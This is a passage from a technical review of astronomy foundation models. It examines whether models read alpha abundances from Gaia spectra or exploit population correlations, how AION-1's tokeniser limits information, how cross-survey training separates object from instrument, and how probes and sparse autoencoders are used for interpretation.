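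The weak response to synthetic spectra is also ambiguous. The model's prediction changed by 0.05 dex for a true difference of 0.4 dex, or one eighth of the true change. The statistically optimal predictor in the earlier abundance calculation captured a similar fraction, one sixth. A model that made the best possible use of a weak alpha signal would therefore under-respond in the same way.

Gavel and colleagues also applied the model trained on observed spectra to 5,783 stars from Gaia-Enceladus. The model failed to reproduce these stars' true alpha ratios, but its estimates varied with iron content differently than they did for the GALAH stars, so it was using some property besides iron.

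An information limit can be calculated without knowing what a particular algorithm has learned. In *Information content of BP/RP spectra in Gaia DR3*, Witten, Aguado and colleagues (2022) blurred theoretical stellar spectra to Gaia's resolution and took the noise from Gaia's published signal-to-noise estimates. They changed each stellar property by one step of the theoretical grid, recorded the change in flux, and computed the Fisher matrix for temperature, surface gravity, metal content and alpha ratio together.

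Their main results are for stars of magnitude 16. (Fainter stars have larger magnitudes, and a difference of five is a factor of 100 in brightness.) For these stars, the spectra determine temperature to about 100 K. The precision limit for metal content is about 0.1 dex for cool or metal-rich stars and 1 dex or more for hot, metal-poor ones. For the alpha ratio, the limit is below 0.3 dex only for stars that have about the Sun's metal content and are cooler than about 5,000 K. For many other stars it is of order 1 dex, almost as wide as the full range in the theoretical spectra (−0.4 to 1.0). Higher temperature and lower metal content both make absorption lines shallower, so a change in abundance alters the flux less.

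These are best-case figures, since Witten and colleagues left out the reddening of starlight by dust. But they depend on theoretical spectra, which may lack an alpha-sensitive feature that real stars show. Researchers also disagree about how far the figures apply to brighter stars. Witten and colleagues say the uncertainties in temperature, gravity and metal content are of the same order from magnitude 5 to 16. But in *Metallicity and α-abundance for 48 million stars in low-extinction regions*, Hattori (2024) reads from the same plot that the uncertainty in metal content is about four times smaller at magnitude 13 than at 16, and suggests that the uncertainty in the alpha ratio may also be several times smaller.

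Hattori therefore trained a different tree-based model on 115,547 brighter stars with little dust in front of them. Nearly all had labels from APOGEE, an infrared survey with high-resolution spectra. Hattori kept a fifth of the stars for testing, and only about 4% of those were fainter than magnitude 15. The model's error in the alpha ratio was 0.044 dex, compared with 0.140 dex for a benchmark that gave each star another star's value.

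That benchmark makes the model look better than it is. Swapping values at random gives an error $\sqrt{2}$ times the spread of the sample, so the spread is 0.099 dex. Always predicting the average would give an error of that size. The model's $R^2$ is then about 0.81, the same as for the metallicity-only predictor in the earlier example.

The formula for the combined limit gives a rough idea of how much of this accuracy the alpha signal could supply by itself. With a spread of 0.099 dex, an error of 0.044 dex would require a limit from the spectrum of about 0.05 dex. Dividing the 0.3 dex of Witten and colleagues by Hattori's factor of four gives a limit of 0.075 dex, which makes the lowest possible error 0.060 dex. This is larger than 0.044 dex, so on these numbers correlations supply some of the accuracy. The coolest stars could change that conclusion, because 0.3 dex is the upper end of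 the range for cool, metal-rich stars.

Hattori also tested which wavelengths mattered by shuffling the flux in a few neighbouring pixels among the test stars and recording how much the error grew. Much of the alpha information came from the region around the sodium lines at 589 nanometres, and some from a magnesium line at 516 nanometres. Magnesium is an alpha element, but sodium is not. Among stars with the same iron content, those with more sodium tend to have more magnesium, so the model was probably using the sodium lines to infer the alpha abundance. A model can therefore rely on a real absorption line and still be using a population correlation, if the line comes from an element other than those it is meant to measure.

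Hattori checked the predictions against the stars' motions, which were not among the model's inputs. Giants with high and low predicted alpha ratios moved differently even at the same predicted metal content, as earlier studies of the Milky Way's disc had found. Cool dwarf stars showed a similar difference, but warm dwarfs did not. Stars on orbits typical of Gaia-Enceladus also had predicted abundances that followed that galaxy's known sequence, which Gavel and colleagues' model had failed to reproduce.

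The motions are good evidence that the predictions contain information beyond metal content, but weaker evidence that this information comes from alpha elements. A star's motion is also related to its age, and old and young giants of the same composition differ in mass, temperature and gravity. The match on metal content was also imperfect. When the model underestimated a star's metal content by 0.10 dex, it overestimated the alpha ratio by 0.02 dex on average.

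A smaller error would not be enough to show that the model uses the physical signal. Fallows and Sanders (2024), in *Stellar Atmospheric Parameters From Gaia BP/RP Spectra using Uncertain Neural Networks*, reached an error of 0.025 dex on held-out APOGEE stars. Their network also received infrared colours and a brightness measure derived from parallax, so we can't tell from that error how much the spectra contributed. They note that the network's predictions would be expected to form two alpha sequences anyway, because such models tend to reproduce the distribution of their training data. For stars with less than about a fifth of the Sun's iron content, the alpha predictions diverged considerably from APOGEE's values.

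Fallows and Sanders also checked whether their network responds to the spectral features that physics predicts. They used its gradients to estimate how the input spectrum would have to change for each predicted abundance to rise, then compared this with the change in synthetic spectra and with the difference between groups of observed stars with high and low abundances. The network's pattern often differed from the synthetic one. For iron, it showed little sensitivity to the magnesium features near 520 nanometres, which reliably indicate metal content, and large peaks at the red end that probably belong to the CN molecule. Fallows and Sanders suggest that the network exploits correlations between iron, carbon and nitrogen. The mismatch is a warning rather than proof, because the gradients don't determine a unique spectrum and the result depends on how the inputs were weighted.

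### A model trained without stellar labels

Each of these trained models could have learned the correlation from its labels. Laroche and Speagle (2024), in *Closing the stellar labels gap*, tried to remove that possibility by training on spectra alone, without any temperatures or abundances. Their model, a variational autoencoder, compresses each spectrum into six numbers and reconstructs the spectrum from them. They trained it on the BP/RP spectra of about 450,000 stars.

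They then tested whether a classifier could distinguish high-alpha from low-alpha giants better with the six numbers than with the usual labels. They took 123,804 giants cooler than 5,000 K with precise APOGEE labels, trained separate classifiers on 90% of them, and scored the classifiers on the rest.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Score for high-alpha stars | Score for low-alpha stars |
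|---|---|---|---|
| Metal content | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Metal content, temperature, gravity | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| The same, with infrared colours | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Six numbers from the autoencoder | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

Laroche and Speagle also averaged the spectra of stars with the same metal content and found that the six numbers still changed as the alpha ratio rose. They conclude that BP/RP spectra contain real alpha information for stars cooler than 5,000 K.

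The gap between 0.70 and 0.84 is less impressive than it looks, because the classifiers trained on labels were poor. The scores in the table are consistent only if they are the share of each true class that a classifier recovered, and if roughly 27% of the test stars are high-alpha. Calling every star low-alpha would then be right about 73% of the time, more often than any of the three classifiers trained on labels. Adding temperature and gravity also made the classifier much worse at finding high-alpha stars. A badly fitted classifier is the simpler explanation for that drop, though Laroche and Speagle take it as further evidence that the six numbers contain alpha information.

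Even so, 84% is clearly better than 73%, so the six numbers contain information that separates the two groups. The source of that information is less certain. The autoencoder never received labels, but the classifier did, and it could use anything the six numbers encode, including carbon and nitrogen, which were not among the labels in the comparison. Laroche and Speagle also found that Gaia-Enceladus stars differ from the rest mainly in the number that tracks metal content most closely. Those stars are metal-poor, so metal content could explain the separation without any contribution from alpha elements.

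The five studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Gavel, Witten, Hattori and their colleagues all found the alpha ratio difficult or impossible to recover for stars warmer than about 5,000 K. Witten and colleagues found a usable signal in cool stars with about the Sun's metal content, which is consistent with Laroche and Speagle's positive result. The remaining dispute is over how much of a model's accuracy on cool giants comes from absorption by alpha elements and how much from sodium, carbon, nitrogen or age. A Fisher calculation for bright, cool giants in which the sodium, carbon and nitrogen abundances also vary freely would show how much information about the alpha ratio is left. Researchers could then test the models directly on observed giants that differ only in their alpha ratio.

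### Signals that a tokeniser discards

Even when the telescope has recorded a signal, AION-1's transformer, the network that processes the tokens, may never receive it. Let $y$ be the physical quantity, $x$ the recorded data, $t$ the tokens and $\hat y$ the model's prediction. If the tokens are the model's only input, then

$$I(y;\hat y) \le I(y;t) \le I(y;x),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. This result, the data-processing inequality, means that no later computation can restore what the tokeniser has removed.

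The size of a tokeniser's vocabulary says little about how much it transmits, because it may rarely use most of its codes. A better measure is the effective number of codes, or perplexity. To calculate it, count how often each code $k$ occurs in a large sample, convert the counts to frequencies $p_k$, and compute

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Four codes that occur equally often give $N_{\text{eff}} = 4$. If one accounts for 97% of the tokens and the other three for 1% each, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.18.

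Kendiukhov measured code use in AION-1 over 1.15 million tokens. The image tokeniser used about 360 of its 4,375 codes (8.3%). On patches that contained the source, the effective number was 28, and those codes form a one-dimensional scale of brightness. The spectrum tokeniser had an effective 934 codes out of 1,024. An image token on the source therefore carries at most about 4.8 bits of information on average (the base-2 logarithm of 28), and a spectrum token about 9.9.

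A low number can result from the images as well as from a fault in the tokeniser. Each token covers 4 by 4 pixels, about the width of the atmospheric blur in these surveys, so a patch may contain little fine structure to encode. The arrangement of bright and faint codes across patches also describes a galaxy's size and shape. This may explain why images improved AION-1's redshift predictions in the tests by Parker and colleagues, even though the model already had the catalogue brightness. A one-dimensional scale is more likely to lose properties that change a patch without changing its brightness much, such as a slight difference in colour or a faint dust lane.

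Redshift has a different bottleneck, which is the spacing of its codes. AION-1's 1,024 redshift codes cover roughly equal shares of the training objects, so they are closely spaced at common redshifts and widely spaced at rare ones. If a tenth of the training objects lay between redshifts 1 and 2, about 100 codes would cover that range, each about 0.01 wide. Even if the model always picked the right code, the typical error would be the width divided by $\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.003, whereas the lines in a good spectrum can fix a redshift to around 0.0001. Kendiukhov found that this grid limits the precision of AION-1's redshift output, rather than a lack of information. A separate head that returns a continuous number from the encoder's representation avoids the grid's rounding error, but it still depends on the image codes.

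A larger transformer does not remove either limit, because extra parameters can only improve the use of information that the tokeniser preserves. Kendiukhov found the same code use in the 860-million-parameter model as in the 314-million-parameter one. Preserving more information would take a better image tokeniser or a finer redshift grid.

A tester can tokenise an input with and without a particular signal and count the tokens that differ. If none differ, no model that receives only those tokens can use the signal. This check is needed before removing a spectral line from AION-1's input, because otherwise a null result could just mean that the tokeniser had already lost the line. If some tokens do differ, the tester can train the same small network separately on the original data and on the tokeniser's reconstruction, then compare the results to see how much accuracy is lost in the conversion.

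### Absence refutes a claim, but presence does not confirm it

If the information limit is much larger than the differences between objects, a model cannot be measuring the quantity in individual objects, however accurate its predictions are. It could still measure the average of a large group, as in the earlier abundance example, if its estimates are unbiased. This conclusion is only as reliable as the simulator, so repeating the calculation with independent theoretical spectra is a useful check. Witten and colleagues did this for temperature, gravity and metal content, and the two sets of spectra gave consistent limits.

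A favourable limit establishes much less, because a model can receive information without using it. Kendiukhov found a clear case in images where a galaxy overlaps its neighbours. For each image, AION-1 received two object maps, one marking only the central galaxy and one also marking its neighbours. The maps differed in 28–39% of their tokens, so the distinction reached the transformer. The additional area contained a median of 1.05 units of light, but AION-1's brightness estimate changed by only 0.016 units.

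## Separating the object from the instrument that observed it

A spectrum or image contains information about both the object and the telescope that recorded it. A model's representation may keep either or both, and the two are hard to separate using data from a single survey because the same equipment and software produced every observation. Two surveys that cover the same patch of sky provide a natural experiment, since their archives include the same object recorded by different instruments and different objects recorded by the same instrument.

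### What each comparison holds fixed

Suppose survey $k$ measures one quantity for object $j$, and the reading is

$$x_{jk} = s_j + b_k + n_{jk},$$

where $s_j$ is the true value, $b_k$ is the instrument's offset and $n_{jk}$ is noise. Subtracting two surveys' readings of one object cancels $s_j$ and leaves the difference between the instruments. Subtracting two objects' readings within one survey cancels $b_k$ and leaves the difference between the objects.

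| Comparison | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| One galaxy in two surveys | Mass, composition, distance, orientation, dust along the line of sight | Telescope, detector, exposure, software |
| Neighbouring galaxies in one survey | Telescope, software and, roughly, the blur and depth of the images | The galaxies |

The first comparison works only if the object has not changed between observations, which is a safe assumption for most galaxies but not for variable stars. The equation gives the same readings if a constant is added to every $b_k$ and subtracted from every $s_j$, so no amount of overlap can reveal an error common to all the instruments.

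Astronomers used this reasoning before foundation models existed. In half-sibling regression, they predict a star's brightness record from those of other stars on the same detector. Distant stars don't influence one another, so the predictable part probably comes from the telescope, and astronomers subtract it. *From stellar light to astrophysical insight* (2025) describes how Soichiro Hattori and colleagues used the method to remove scattered light from observations by TESS, a satellite that searches for planets. Most instrument effects are more complicated than an offset, though, and researchers have recently trained neural networks to separate them from the object's signal.

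### Two representations for each light curve

*Causal Foundation Models* (Audenaert, Muthukrishna et al., 2025) trains a network on triplets of light curves, which record a star's brightness over time. Each triplet has an anchor curve, a curve of the same star from a different instrument, and a curve of a different star from the anchor's instrument. Two encoders with the same design but separate parameters process every curve. One returns a stellar vector and the other an instrument vector, and a decoder combines the two to reconstruct the curve.

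A contrastive loss determines what goes into each vector. For the stellar encoder, the positives $p$ of an anchor $a$ are vectors of the same star seen through other instruments, and the negatives $n$ are vectors of other stars. All have length 1, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = -\log \frac{\sum_p e^{a\cdot p/\tau}}{\sum_p e^{a\cdot p/\tau} + \sum_n e^{a\cdot n/\tau}}.$$

The product $a\cdot p$ is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches. With $\tau = 0.1$, one positive at $a\cdot p = 0.9$ and one negative, the loss is 0.31 if $a\cdot n = 0.8$ and 0.0003 if $a\cdot n = 0.1$. Training therefore pulls vectors from the same star together and pushes vectors from different stars apart. A trace of the telescope in these vectors makes it harder to match a star's curves across telescopes, so the stellar encoder lowers its loss by discarding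 that trace. The instrument encoder uses the same formula, with curves from the same instrument as positives.

Audenaert and colleagues simulated their data, so they knew what produced every curve. They generated 40,000 curves of 2,000 stars, observed through 17 instrument configurations. Thirteen parameters control each star's signal, and each instrument multiplies that signal by a varying factor and adds a varying offset.

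They then trained small networks to predict the main stellar parameter, which sets the star's period. Networks using the stellar vectors predicted it at least as well as an ordinary foundation model given ten times as many labelled curves. That model had also learned to match curves of the same star, but it had a single representation. The advantage therefore came from representing the instrument separately, rather than from repeated observations alone.

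The separation was incomplete, because the instrument vectors also correlated moderately with the main stellar parameter. Audenaert and colleagues suggest that an instrument may distort bright stars differently from faint ones. Their simulator has a similar effect, since it cuts off signals beyond a fixed range, so a star with large swings in brightness loses more of its signal.

### Reconstructing a galaxy as another telescope would see it

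Mercader-Perez and colleagues applied the triplet idea to about 100,000 real galaxies that appear in both the Legacy Surveys and HSC. They kept the four colour filters that the surveys share, put the brightnesses on one scale, and cropped each pair of images to the same patch of sky. They replaced the contrastive loss with a reconstruction task:

1. Choose a target, for example the HSC image of galaxy A.
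2. Give the physics encoder the Legacy image of galaxy A, which it compresses to 64 numbers.
3. Give the instrument encoder HSC images of up to five other galaxies within 3 arcminutes of A, where the blur and depth should be similar.
4. Have the decoder produce the HSC image of A from the two encodings.

Neither encoder receives the target. The physics encoder has only the Legacy image, so to reduce the error, the model must get the blur and noise of the HSC image from the instrument encoder. The instrument encoder has only the neighbours, so the model must get the shape of galaxy A from the physics encoder.

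The decoder uses flow matching, a method for turning random noise into an image. Training blends a noise image $x_0$ with the target $x_1$ to give $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the decoder learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from the blend and the encodings. The blend contains part of the target, but after training the decoder starts from pure noise, so its only information about the target comes from the encodings. Generating again with different noise gives a range of plausible images.

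The instrument encoding depends heavily on the choice of neighbours. Replacing them with five random galaxies from the survey reduced its $R^2$ from 0.68 to 0.20 for the depth of the Legacy images, and from 0.50 to nearly zero for the number of exposures. Recovery of physical properties changed only modestly.

To check that the decoder uses both encodings as intended, the team took 256 held-out galaxies and replaced one encoding at a time with that of a donor galaxy from the same survey. With HSC as the target survey, the mean squared error of reconstruction was 0.058 without a swap. When they swapped the physics encoding, the error was 0.970 against the original galaxy and 0.058 against the donor, while the noise level still followed the original image. When they swapped the instrument encoding, the error barely changed (0.060), but the noise level followed the donor's image, with a correlation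 of 0.89. The separation was less clean with Legacy as the target, where that correlation was 0.69.

The team also tested whether software built for one survey works on images translated from the other. They trained a network to measure ellipticity on 25,000 real HSC images, then applied it unchanged to HSC-like images generated from Legacy images of held-out galaxies. Its $R^2$ was 0.82 on real images and 0.81 on generated ones, so the translation preserves a galaxy's overall shape. Ellipticity is an easy case, because Legacy images show it too. For details that only HSC can resolve, the decoder has to rely on what is typical of similar galaxies, and Mercader-Perez and colleagues warn that generated images cannot replace real observations.

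### Two baselines for the probe scores

Mercader-Perez and colleagues also trained probes on 90% of 5,469 matched galaxies and tested them on the rest. For both encoders, each probe received the encodings of the HSC and Legacy images together. The table gives $R^2$ for some of the properties.

| Property | Physics encoder | Instrument encoder | AION-1 | Untrained network | Other survey's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
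| Ellipticity (one component) | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.61 | – |
| Redshift | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.51 | – |
| Stellar mass | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 | – |
| Average stellar age | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.09 | – |
| Depth of Legacy image | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Blur of Legacy image | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Blur of HSC image | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Dust reddening (Legacy) | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

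AION-1 did better than the physics encoder on all seven physical properties tested, by 0.01 to 0.10. It also uses 768 numbers to represent each image, compared with the physics encoder's 64, and it learned from a much larger dataset. The physics encoder's advantage is that it retains less information about image depth and the number of exposures.

The untrained network has the same design as the encoders but random, frozen weights. Even random filters pass on a galaxy's brightness, colour and size, from which a probe can estimate redshift with an $R^2$ of 0.51. The instrument encoder scores 0.54, so training added almost none of its redshift information. Without this baseline, 0.54 would suggest that training had put a lot of physics into the instrument encoding. For ellipticity, training removed information, lowering the score from 0.61 to 0.42. The remaining redshift information is still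 a problem for anyone who needs an encoding free of physics, whether or not it came from training.

For the last column, the team trained a new network to predict one survey's observing conditions directly from the other survey's image. An HSC image cannot record the blur of a Legacy image, so any success must come from something the surveys share, such as dust or a link between sky position and observing conditions. The physics encoder scored below this baseline on every instrument property. Mercader-Perez and colleagues interpret this as verifying that the physics encoding contains no information specific to one instrument.

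That conclusion is too strong. A score of 0.19 for Legacy depth could come partly from private information and still fall below 0.21, because the encoder may not have kept everything the surveys share. The score for Legacy blur is also more than twice that of the untrained network and almost equal to AION-1's. A sharper test would probe the physics encodings of the HSC and Legacy images separately. Only the Legacy encoding could contain private Legacy information, so a higher score for Legacy conditions from that encoding than from the HSC encoding would suggest a leak.

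The untrained network also provides the zero point for measuring how many matched galaxies the method needs. Averaged over the seven physical properties, the untrained network scored 0.394 and the fully trained physics encoder 0.639. With only 1,000 matched galaxies, about 1% of the full set, the score was 0.593, so the model gained

$$\frac{0.593 - 0.394}{0.639 - 0.394} \approx 81\%$$

of the full improvement. For instrument properties it gained only 34% (Legacy) and 27% (HSC). The smaller model still drew its neighbours from about 468,000 galaxies, most of them unmatched, and its probes had the usual number of labels. The result is therefore encouraging for a new survey that has plenty of its own data but little overlap with older ones.

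Removing instrument information can also remove physics. Training the same encoders with a contrastive loss removed all usable information about Legacy depth from the physics encoding ($R^2$ of −0.01, against 0.17 for the reconstruction model). But the encoding also scored lower on six of the seven physical properties and lost most of the benefit of HSC's sharper images. Detail visible only in HSC doesn't help match an HSC image with its Legacy counterpart, so a contrastive loss doesn't reward the encoder for keeping it. *JAISP* describes a similar problem with Rubin and Euclid images. Features trained to agree across the two telescopes did not retain the precise positions of sources, so *JAISP* switched to predicting the image in one filter from those in the other nine.

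### Artefacts among apparent discoveries

Astronomers search a model's representations for unusual objects, but an instrument fault can look as unusual as a rare galaxy. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, Siudek, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025) trained the foundation model AstroPT on about 300,000 Euclid galaxies. They removed every source with a quality warning, then searched the representations with two standard algorithms.

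The algorithms gave very different results for the model trained only on visible-light images. Local outlier factor, which flags objects in sparser surroundings than their neighbours, mostly returned cosmic rays, bright stars close to the target and ghost reflections, all of which the standard checks had missed. Isolation forest, which flags objects that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, mostly returned large galaxies with rich structure, some of them with rings. Mercader-Perez and colleagues cite this work as finding that instrument effects dominated the outliers, and Muthukrishna, Mercader-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Motivated Foundation Models*, use it to illustrate that such anomalies are often artefacts. That description fits the results from local outlier factor but not those from isolation forest.

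The instruments also left a more obvious trace in AstroPT's representations. When Siudek and colleagues added brightness measurements from ground-based telescopes, the representations split into two main branches. The split followed the fields' positions on the sky because different telescopes had observed the northern and southern fields.

Mercader-Perez and colleagues ranked the outliers in their own two encodings using the method that had found instrument faults in AION-1's representations. The twelve most unusual galaxies in the physics encoding included mergers and disturbed systems and showed no visible artefacts. The top twelve in the instrument encoding had the same kinds of fault as AION-1's top twelve. This is promising, but it rests on a visual check of twelve images per representation and one ranking method. A firmer test would use several algorithms, since the choice of algorithm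 changed the Euclid result so much, and would have people count the artefacts in a larger sample without knowing which model had selected each image.

### Artefacts and selection effects that survive the comparison

Rubin and Euclid both calibrate their positions against Gaia, yet *JAISP* found a consistent offset of 9–10 milliarcseconds between the two surveys. Comparing them would not reveal an error in Gaia's own positions, because it would shift both surveys by the same amount.

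Dust in the Milky Way is a more common shared effect, because it dims and reddens an object in every survey. Zhao, Wyse and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA for astronomy*, trained encoders to agree on the same stars across four spectroscopic surveys, and they caution that the effect of dust can remain in the result. In the galaxy model, by contrast, much of the dust information went to the instrument encoding, and the physics encoder scored lower for reddening (0.16) than the untrained network (0.23). Neighbouring galaxies lie behind similar dust, so they could supply that information to the decoder. Whether a shared effect stays in the encoding of the object therefore depends on which comparisons the training includes.

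Some properties don't fit clearly with either the object or the instrument. Redshift changes a galaxy's apparent brightness, size and colours, but the depth and blur of the image also affect the galaxy's measured brightness and size. An encoder may need some information about the sizes of the galaxies to describe the blur accurately, so some overlap between the two encodings is unavoidable.

The matched objects are also a selected sample, because a galaxy that HSC detects but Legacy misses never forms a pair. Zhao and colleagues note that their matched stars passed cuts on brightness and colour. HSC covers only about 6% of the Legacy Surveys' area, so applying the galaxy model to the rest assumes that the overlap is representative. Zhao and Ting report a related weakness in SpecCLIP, an earlier model that aligns stellar spectra. After it was adapted to DESI with a few labels, it was less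 accurate for stars with rare properties.

Pathologists can avoid part of this problem by scanning the same tissue on several machines. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that foundation models still show scanner bias on such data. Adding a contrastive loss during task-specific training to predict a lung cancer mutation made the predictions more consistent across scanners without reducing their accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) found that a small update trained on matched images also improved existing encoders on most other tasks. But rescanning doesn't change which patients supplied the tissue, so any correlations in that group remain.

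### Why population correlations survive a change of instrument

In the earlier example, metallicity $m$ and the abundance $a$ of one element have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose a coarse spectrograph records only $m$, while a sharp one records both. The encoders for the two spectrographs can agree perfectly on every star if both encode $m$ and ignore $a$. A probe trained to predict $a$ from either encoding returns the metallicity-only estimate, $0.9m$. It gives the same answer for a star whichever spectrograph observed it, so it passes any test of consistency between the instruments without using the element's own line.

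A reconstruction task has the same weakness. If a decoder generates the sharp spectrum from the coarse one, its average prediction puts the element's line at the strength expected for $0.9m$. For a star from Gaia-Enceladus with an unusually low abundance, the generated spectrum would on average show a line of normal strength. The decoder may vary the line between samples, but those variations follow the spread in the training population and contain no information about that star.

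Both failures occur because metallicity and abundance do not vary independently in the pairs being compared. Both properties belong to the star, so observing it with a different telescope changes neither, and comparing the two observations cannot show which property the model relies on. Neighbouring stars in one survey differ in both properties, but their differences follow the correlation in the population.

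Mathematical results on learning from several views have a similar limit. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) proves that, under stated assumptions, the learned representation $\hat c$ contains all the information $c$ that the views share and nothing else, meaning $\hat c = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the representation separates the individual quantities in $c$. If both views record $m$ and $a$, the representation could consist of $m + a$ and $m - a$ and still satisfy the theorem.

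The experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell the difference in practice. They aligned the representations of Gaia's coarse spectra with those of the sharper surveys, using only the knowledge of which spectra came from the same star, and no stellar labels. They then trained linear probes to predict the alpha ratio from the Gaia representations. With 200 labelled stars, $R^2$ was 0.61 after alignment and 0.31 without it. With 10,000, it was 0.79 and 0.58.

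Zhao and colleagues conclude that the sharper spectra help the model find chemical information already present in Gaia's spectra. But the scores would also rise if the Gaia encoder had learned to infer the alpha ratio from other properties visible in both spectra. Some of the information clearly comes from such correlations. The two leading directions of the aligned representation mainly track temperature and surface gravity, yet a nonlinear probe on those two directions alone predicted the alpha ratio with an $R^2$ of 0.32, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to correlations in the population.

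Their predictions for 8.0 million giants also reproduce the Milky Way's high-alpha and low-alpha sequences. This is weak evidence for a direct measurement, because the training labels alone could produce the same pattern, as Fallows and Sanders noted about their own network.

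## Finding physical quantities in a model's representations

A probe could predict the alpha ratio from the aligned Gaia representations, but part of its success came from the ratio's correlations with temperature and gravity. Any quantity read from a model raises the same doubt. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders can find a pattern that correlates with a physical quantity, but researchers need further controls to show that the pattern represents that quantity rather than something correlated with it.

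### Training a linear probe

A linear probe predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. For object $i$ with representation $h_i$ and known value $y_i$, ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, which reduces overfitting when the representation has hundreds of dimensions and labels are scarce. The tester freezes the model, saves $h_i$ at one layer, fits $w$ and $b$ on training objects, and chooses $\lambda$ on separate validation objects. The tester then reports the score on test objects that were not used for fitting or for choosing $\lambda$.

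The shuffled-label and untrained-network controls described earlier also apply here. The untrained-network control matters most for galaxy images, where the untrained network's representations already predicted redshift with an $R^2$ of 0.51.

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, fitted ridge probes at 14 stages of the smallest AION-1 model, using 67,755 galaxies with DESI spectra. When the model received only catalogue brightness and a dust estimate, probes on its final representation predicted redshift with an $R^2$ of 0.83 and stellar mass with an $R^2$ of 0.77. Adding the image raised these to 0.92 and 0.89. For redshift, the gain in $R^2$ from the image grew from 0.02 to 0.07 in the first of the encoder's twelve blocks, and by only 0.02 more in the other eleven. Probes can locate the layer where a quantity becomes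 easy to read, but Zhang and colleagues found that the component that encodes a property best may matter little to the model's prediction.

The largest gain was for the brightness of the light that enters DESI's 1.5-arcsecond fibre, where $R^2$ rose from 0.70 to 0.95. This quantity is ambiguous, because a galaxy can look faint through the fibre either because it is faint overall or because much of its light falls outside. To isolate spatial extent, Zhang and colleagues switched to the difference between the fibre magnitude and the total magnitude,

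$$\Delta m = m_{\text{fibre}} - m_{\text{total}} = -2.5\log_{10}\frac{F_{\text{fibre}}}{F_{\text{total}}},$$

where $F$ is the flux. If half the light falls outside the fibre, $\Delta m$ is 0.75, however bright the galaxy is. A better choice of label can thus remove a nuisance variable before anyone fits a probe.

### Why a readable quantity may be only a correlate

No choice of label removes every correlate. In the earlier abundance example, a representation that encodes only metallicity still lets a probe predict the abundance with an $R^2$ of 0.81. This problem can persist even when the representation clearly encodes the labelled quantity as well as its correlate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples.

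A max-margin probe can give weight to a quantity that adds nothing to its accuracy. Suppose a representation has two numbers, $p$, which responds only to a star's iron content, and $t$, which responds only to its temperature. The iron-rich stars lie at $(p,t) = (1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and the iron-poor stars at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The sign of $p$ classifies every star correctly, and the nearest star is 1 unit from the boundary. The sign of $p+t$ is also always correct, but the nearest star is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ units from the boundary, which is the largest distance possible. A max-margin probe therefore gives temperature as much weight as iron. This happens because $t$ has the same sign as $p$ for the stars closest to the first boundary.

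The usual remedy is matching, which means pairing objects that differ in the named quantity but have nearly equal values of the nuisance variables, then scoring the reading again on those pairs. A common score for two classes is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the AUROC falls to about 0.5 after matching, the nuisance variables explain the original success.

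### Training a sparse autoencoder

A probe can find only a quantity that someone has already named and measured. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. Its encoder computes a score for each of $M$ learned directions,

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}},$$

keeps the few largest positive scores, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then reconstructs the representation from the surviving scores $z_j$:

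$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j f_j.$$

Training minimises the average of $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. Each direction $f_j$ is a feature of the dictionary, and $z_j$ is its activation. Researchers then propose a name for a feature by comparing its activations with known quantities or looking at the objects that activate it most strongly.

Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same representations equally well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one layer of a language model, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features recurred. *PhysSAE* (2026) measured the same effect in networks trained to solve physical equations. It computes the cosine between every feature in one dictionary and every feature in another,

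$$C_{kl} = \frac{f_k\cdot f'_l}{\lVert f_k\rVert\,\lVert f'_l\rVert},$$

and pairs the features one to one so that the total is as large as possible. Identical features have a cosine of 1, but the average was only about 0.35.

Features can have a low average similarity across dictionaries without being noise, because different features can describe the same subspace. Suppose one dictionary contains two perpendicular unit vectors, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and another contains $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt2$. Both pairs span the same plane, but no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature in the other. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that, in practice, features that failed to recur lay mostly within subspaces that did recur, while the stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction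 and prediction. Someone who names a single feature should therefore retrain the dictionary several times and, if the feature does not recur, check whether its subspace does.

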